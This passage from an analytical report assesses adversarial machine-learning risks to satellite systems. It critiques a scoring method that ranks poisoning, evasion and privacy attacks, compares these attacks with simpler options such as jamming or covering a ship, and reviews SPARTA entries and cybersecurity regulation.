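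They describe these numbers as heuristic indicators for comparison, not measured probabilities.

They applied the method to five uses of machine learning described in the literature. The next table shows the average scores of the five highest-scoring attacks on each use, grouped by the attacker's goal. A dash means none of the five had that goal.

| Use | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
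| Avoiding jamming, low orbit | 6.97 | 6.45 | – |
| Shaping radio beams, geostationary orbit | 9.03 | 8.64 | 8.73 |
| Allocating frequencies | 8.93 | – | – |
| Detecting abnormal signals in network traffic | 8.34 | – | 8.41 |
| Detecting faults from telemetry | 7.23 | 6.26 | 6.36 |

A form of black-box poisoning was among the top five attacks for four of the uses, with an average score of 8.42. A form of black-box evasion was in the top five for two uses, with an average score of 7.99. Shigol and colleagues conclude that attacks on integrity, mainly poisoning and evasion, pose the greatest risk, and that attacks on privacy, such as membership inference, pose less risk.

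### Does the ranking hold up?

In their abstract, Shigol and colleagues call anti-jamming control and telemetry-based fault detection especially vulnerable, but these have the lowest scores of the five uses. They may have been thinking of how much a mission depends on these functions, but they don't explain the mismatch.

The weights could be one reason for the low anti-jamming score. Shigol and colleagues associate anti-jamming mainly with the satellite's command and telemetry system, which is part of the bus and so has a weight of only 0.1. That weight makes sense for an attacker who has to break into the component, but an evasion attack reaches a model through its input, and anyone with a suitable transmitter can change what an anti-jamming controller observes. If the low weight did reduce the score, Shigol and colleagues probably underestimated evasion in this case.

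The evidence that privacy matters less is also weak. For beam shaping, data reconstruction scores 8.73, evasion 8.87 and poisoning 9.35. The 0.14-point gap between reconstruction and evasion means little because the scores depend on rough judgments. For network traffic, privacy attacks score slightly higher than integrity attacks. Across the three uses that have a privacy score, integrity leads by an average of only 0.37 points, whereas the integrity scores for beam shaping and anti-jamming differ by more than 2 points. On these figures, the model's use affects the risk more than the type of attack does.

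Shigol and colleagues report that integrity attacks still ranked highest when they varied the weights. But both of their examples change only the weights for orbits, which depend on the satellite rather than the attack. Suppose poisoning scores 9 and reconstruction scores 8 before weighting, and the weight multiplies both scores. A weight of 0.7 gives 6.3 and 5.6, and a weight of 0.4 gives 3.6 and 3.2. Poisoning scores higher whatever the weight. If FRAME uses the weights this way, changing them could hardly have changed the ranking. A more demanding test would vary each attack's assumed success rate or estimated harm separately.

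The five uses leave out image analysis, which is the most developed use of AI aboard satellites and the one with the most evidence on evasion. Its training data is also the most likely to be secret. A learned beam scheduler, by contrast, may train on simulated traffic that is not worth stealing. Shigol and colleagues correctly remark that membership inference threatens confidentiality but rarely affects operations directly. A score based on harm to the mission will therefore tend to rank privacy attacks low, even if the training images are worth more than the mission.

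The evasion attack that recurs in their results is "interactive" and "decision-based", so it needs many queries. Outsiders can rarely make that many queries to a model on a satellite, so the method may overrate this attack and underrate simpler ones, such as changing the scene or using a surrogate model.

Shigol and colleagues are also inconsistent about the frequency-allocation case. They describe the model as running on the satellite's payload but label it "ground-based" in their chart of scores, and their weights for those two locations differ by a factor of nearly two. The scores are a reasonable way to decide what to examine first, but they are too uncertain to settle whether an operator should spend more on defending against privacy attacks or evasion attacks.

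### Attackers with simpler options

The main argument for treating evasion as a minor threat is that an intruder with command access can simply corrupt or delete the model, as Thummala and colleagues point out. They add that the intruder could drain the satellite's power by making it train for many more rounds than it can handle.

The argument is strong against scenarios in which malicious software on the spacecraft alters each frame before the model receives it, as in Thummala and colleagues' own landing experiment. It also applies to privacy, because an intruder who can copy the training archive doesn't need to reconstruct blurred versions of its pictures.

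Thummala and colleagues' argument is weaker when the attacker wants to stay hidden. If an intruder deletes a model, the operator will probably notice within a few passes and can restore a saved copy. A model poisoned to fail on only one type of ship may remain in use for months. This gives intruders a reason to prefer poisoning to deletion, and Thummala and colleagues do expect them to poison models. Their argument therefore weakens the case for worrying about evasion much more than the case for worrying about poisoning.

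Poisoning can also do more lasting damage. A painted deck can mislead a model only in images that show the deck, while the fault in a poisoned model can affect every image it processes until someone replaces the model. But a poisoner usually has to get bad data or labels past the people who manage the training set. The password thefts and supplier attacks described above make that more plausible. If a system learns from what it observes in orbit, an outsider may be able to supply bad examples without breaking in.

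### Attackers without access

An outsider who can change the scene needs no command access, so Thummala and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to them. Thummala and colleagues consider the primary concern for spacecraft to be attacks that mislead on-board vision by changing a target's physical features. But an outsider also has simpler options. A shipowner can put the ship under a roof or cover it with a tarpaulin, and can often work out when a satellite will pass. A computed pattern is worthwhile only if it does something these methods can't.

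An adversarial pattern might offer an attacker more than a tarpaulin does, because it could make a cloud filter discard a whole scene, but nobody has built the 4-square-kilometre pattern that did so in the digital experiment. Fooling a model by altering the scene has an unusually low barrier to entry, but there is little evidence that it works on images taken from orbit.

Jamming has a long record, works whether or not the satellite uses AI, and requires no knowledge of a model. It is also conspicuous, and its effect generally ends when the transmitter stops. Where a receiver depends on a trained model, an attacker could combine jamming with an adversarial attack. An optimised signal can need far less power than random noise, as in the cable tests on Iridium fingerprinting. The main benefit to the jammer would be that the interference is harder to notice and locate.

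Privacy attacks matter most when a model leaves its owner's control. The owner might publish an encoder trained on restricted images, sell a detector to a foreign customer or join a federated project with a competitor. In each case, the other party receives the model or its updates but not the images, so stealing the image archive is no longer easier than attacking the model. If a model was trained only on public images, inversion reveals little that the attacker couldn't download.

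Accidents can also disrupt satellite services. The World Economic Forum cites a Starlink software failure in July 2025 that cut off millions of users. Ordinary software faults, weak passwords and jamming are better-documented dangers than adversarial patterns. But operators still have a reason to spend some money on defending against adversarial patterns now, because they can't easily add another sensor or a larger computer after launch.

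### What SPARTA and the rules ask for

The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, maintains SPARTA, a public matrix of ways to attack a spacecraft. The *SPARTA User Guide* explains that the matrix includes techniques that are possible in theory or that people have demonstrated in laboratories, exercises in orbit and hacking workshops. An entry in SPARTA is therefore not evidence that anyone has used the technique against a real mission.

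At least two entries deal with machine learning, and both concern poisoning. The first, in The Aerospace Corporation's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022), describes an attacker who corrupts science archives, simulated scenes or telemetry used for training. The operator then sends the faulty model to the satellite as a routine update. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training Data* reproduces the entry and lists variants, including wrong labels, biased selection of examples and triggers hidden in harmless-looking images.

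The second entry, in The Aerospace Corporation's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022), covers poisoning that teaches a security detector to ignore an intruder. The phrase "for evasion" in its title refers to avoiding detection, not to changing a trained model's input. SPARTA gives each entry three "notional" risk scores, which appear to be for missions of high, medium and low importance. Poisoning a detector in this way scores 18, 15 and 11, and the more general form of poisoning scores 14, 9 and 9.

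Thummala and colleagues complained in 2024 that SPARTA treated attacks on machine learning only as a way to avoid detection. However, the first entry also covers image classification, guidance aids and planning on the ground. The Aerospace Corporation last revised both entries in March 2026. For both, it recommends a countermeasure called Machine Learning Data Integrity, which makes the integrity of training data a basic security requirement when a mission-critical operation uses AI.

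SPARTA is guidance, so operators have to follow it only if a contract or regulator requires it. Smith (2026) reports in the Executive Gov article *DHS S&T Highlights New SPARTA Resources for Defending Spacecraft Against Cyberattacks* that in March the Aerospace Corporation issued a method for ranking countermeasures, with support from the US Department of Homeland Security. According to the article, the method scores each defence on how well it blocks high-risk techniques, how practical it is on a spacecraft and its lifetime cost. The most basic of its three tiers includes enforcing authentication and keeping a list of all software components. Both measures would also make it harder to replace a model or slip in a faulty one through a supplier.

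Binding rules exist for cybersecurity in general. ENISA says that EU law now counts the space sector among essential entities, with strict security requirements from January 2025. ENISA's 2026 assessment still places the sector in a "risk zone" along with healthcare, according to Inside Privacy's *ENISA's NIS360 2026 Report*. In the United States, NIST's 2023 introduction to cybersecurity for commercial satellites did not mention attacks on machine learning, as Thummala and colleagues note. Other laws, such as the EU's AI Act, may add duties for particular models.

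General security rules can reduce the risk of poisoning and theft, because those attacks usually require access to someone's computers. The rules do little against a painted deck or a misleading radio signal, which reaches the model through a sensor that is working as designed.
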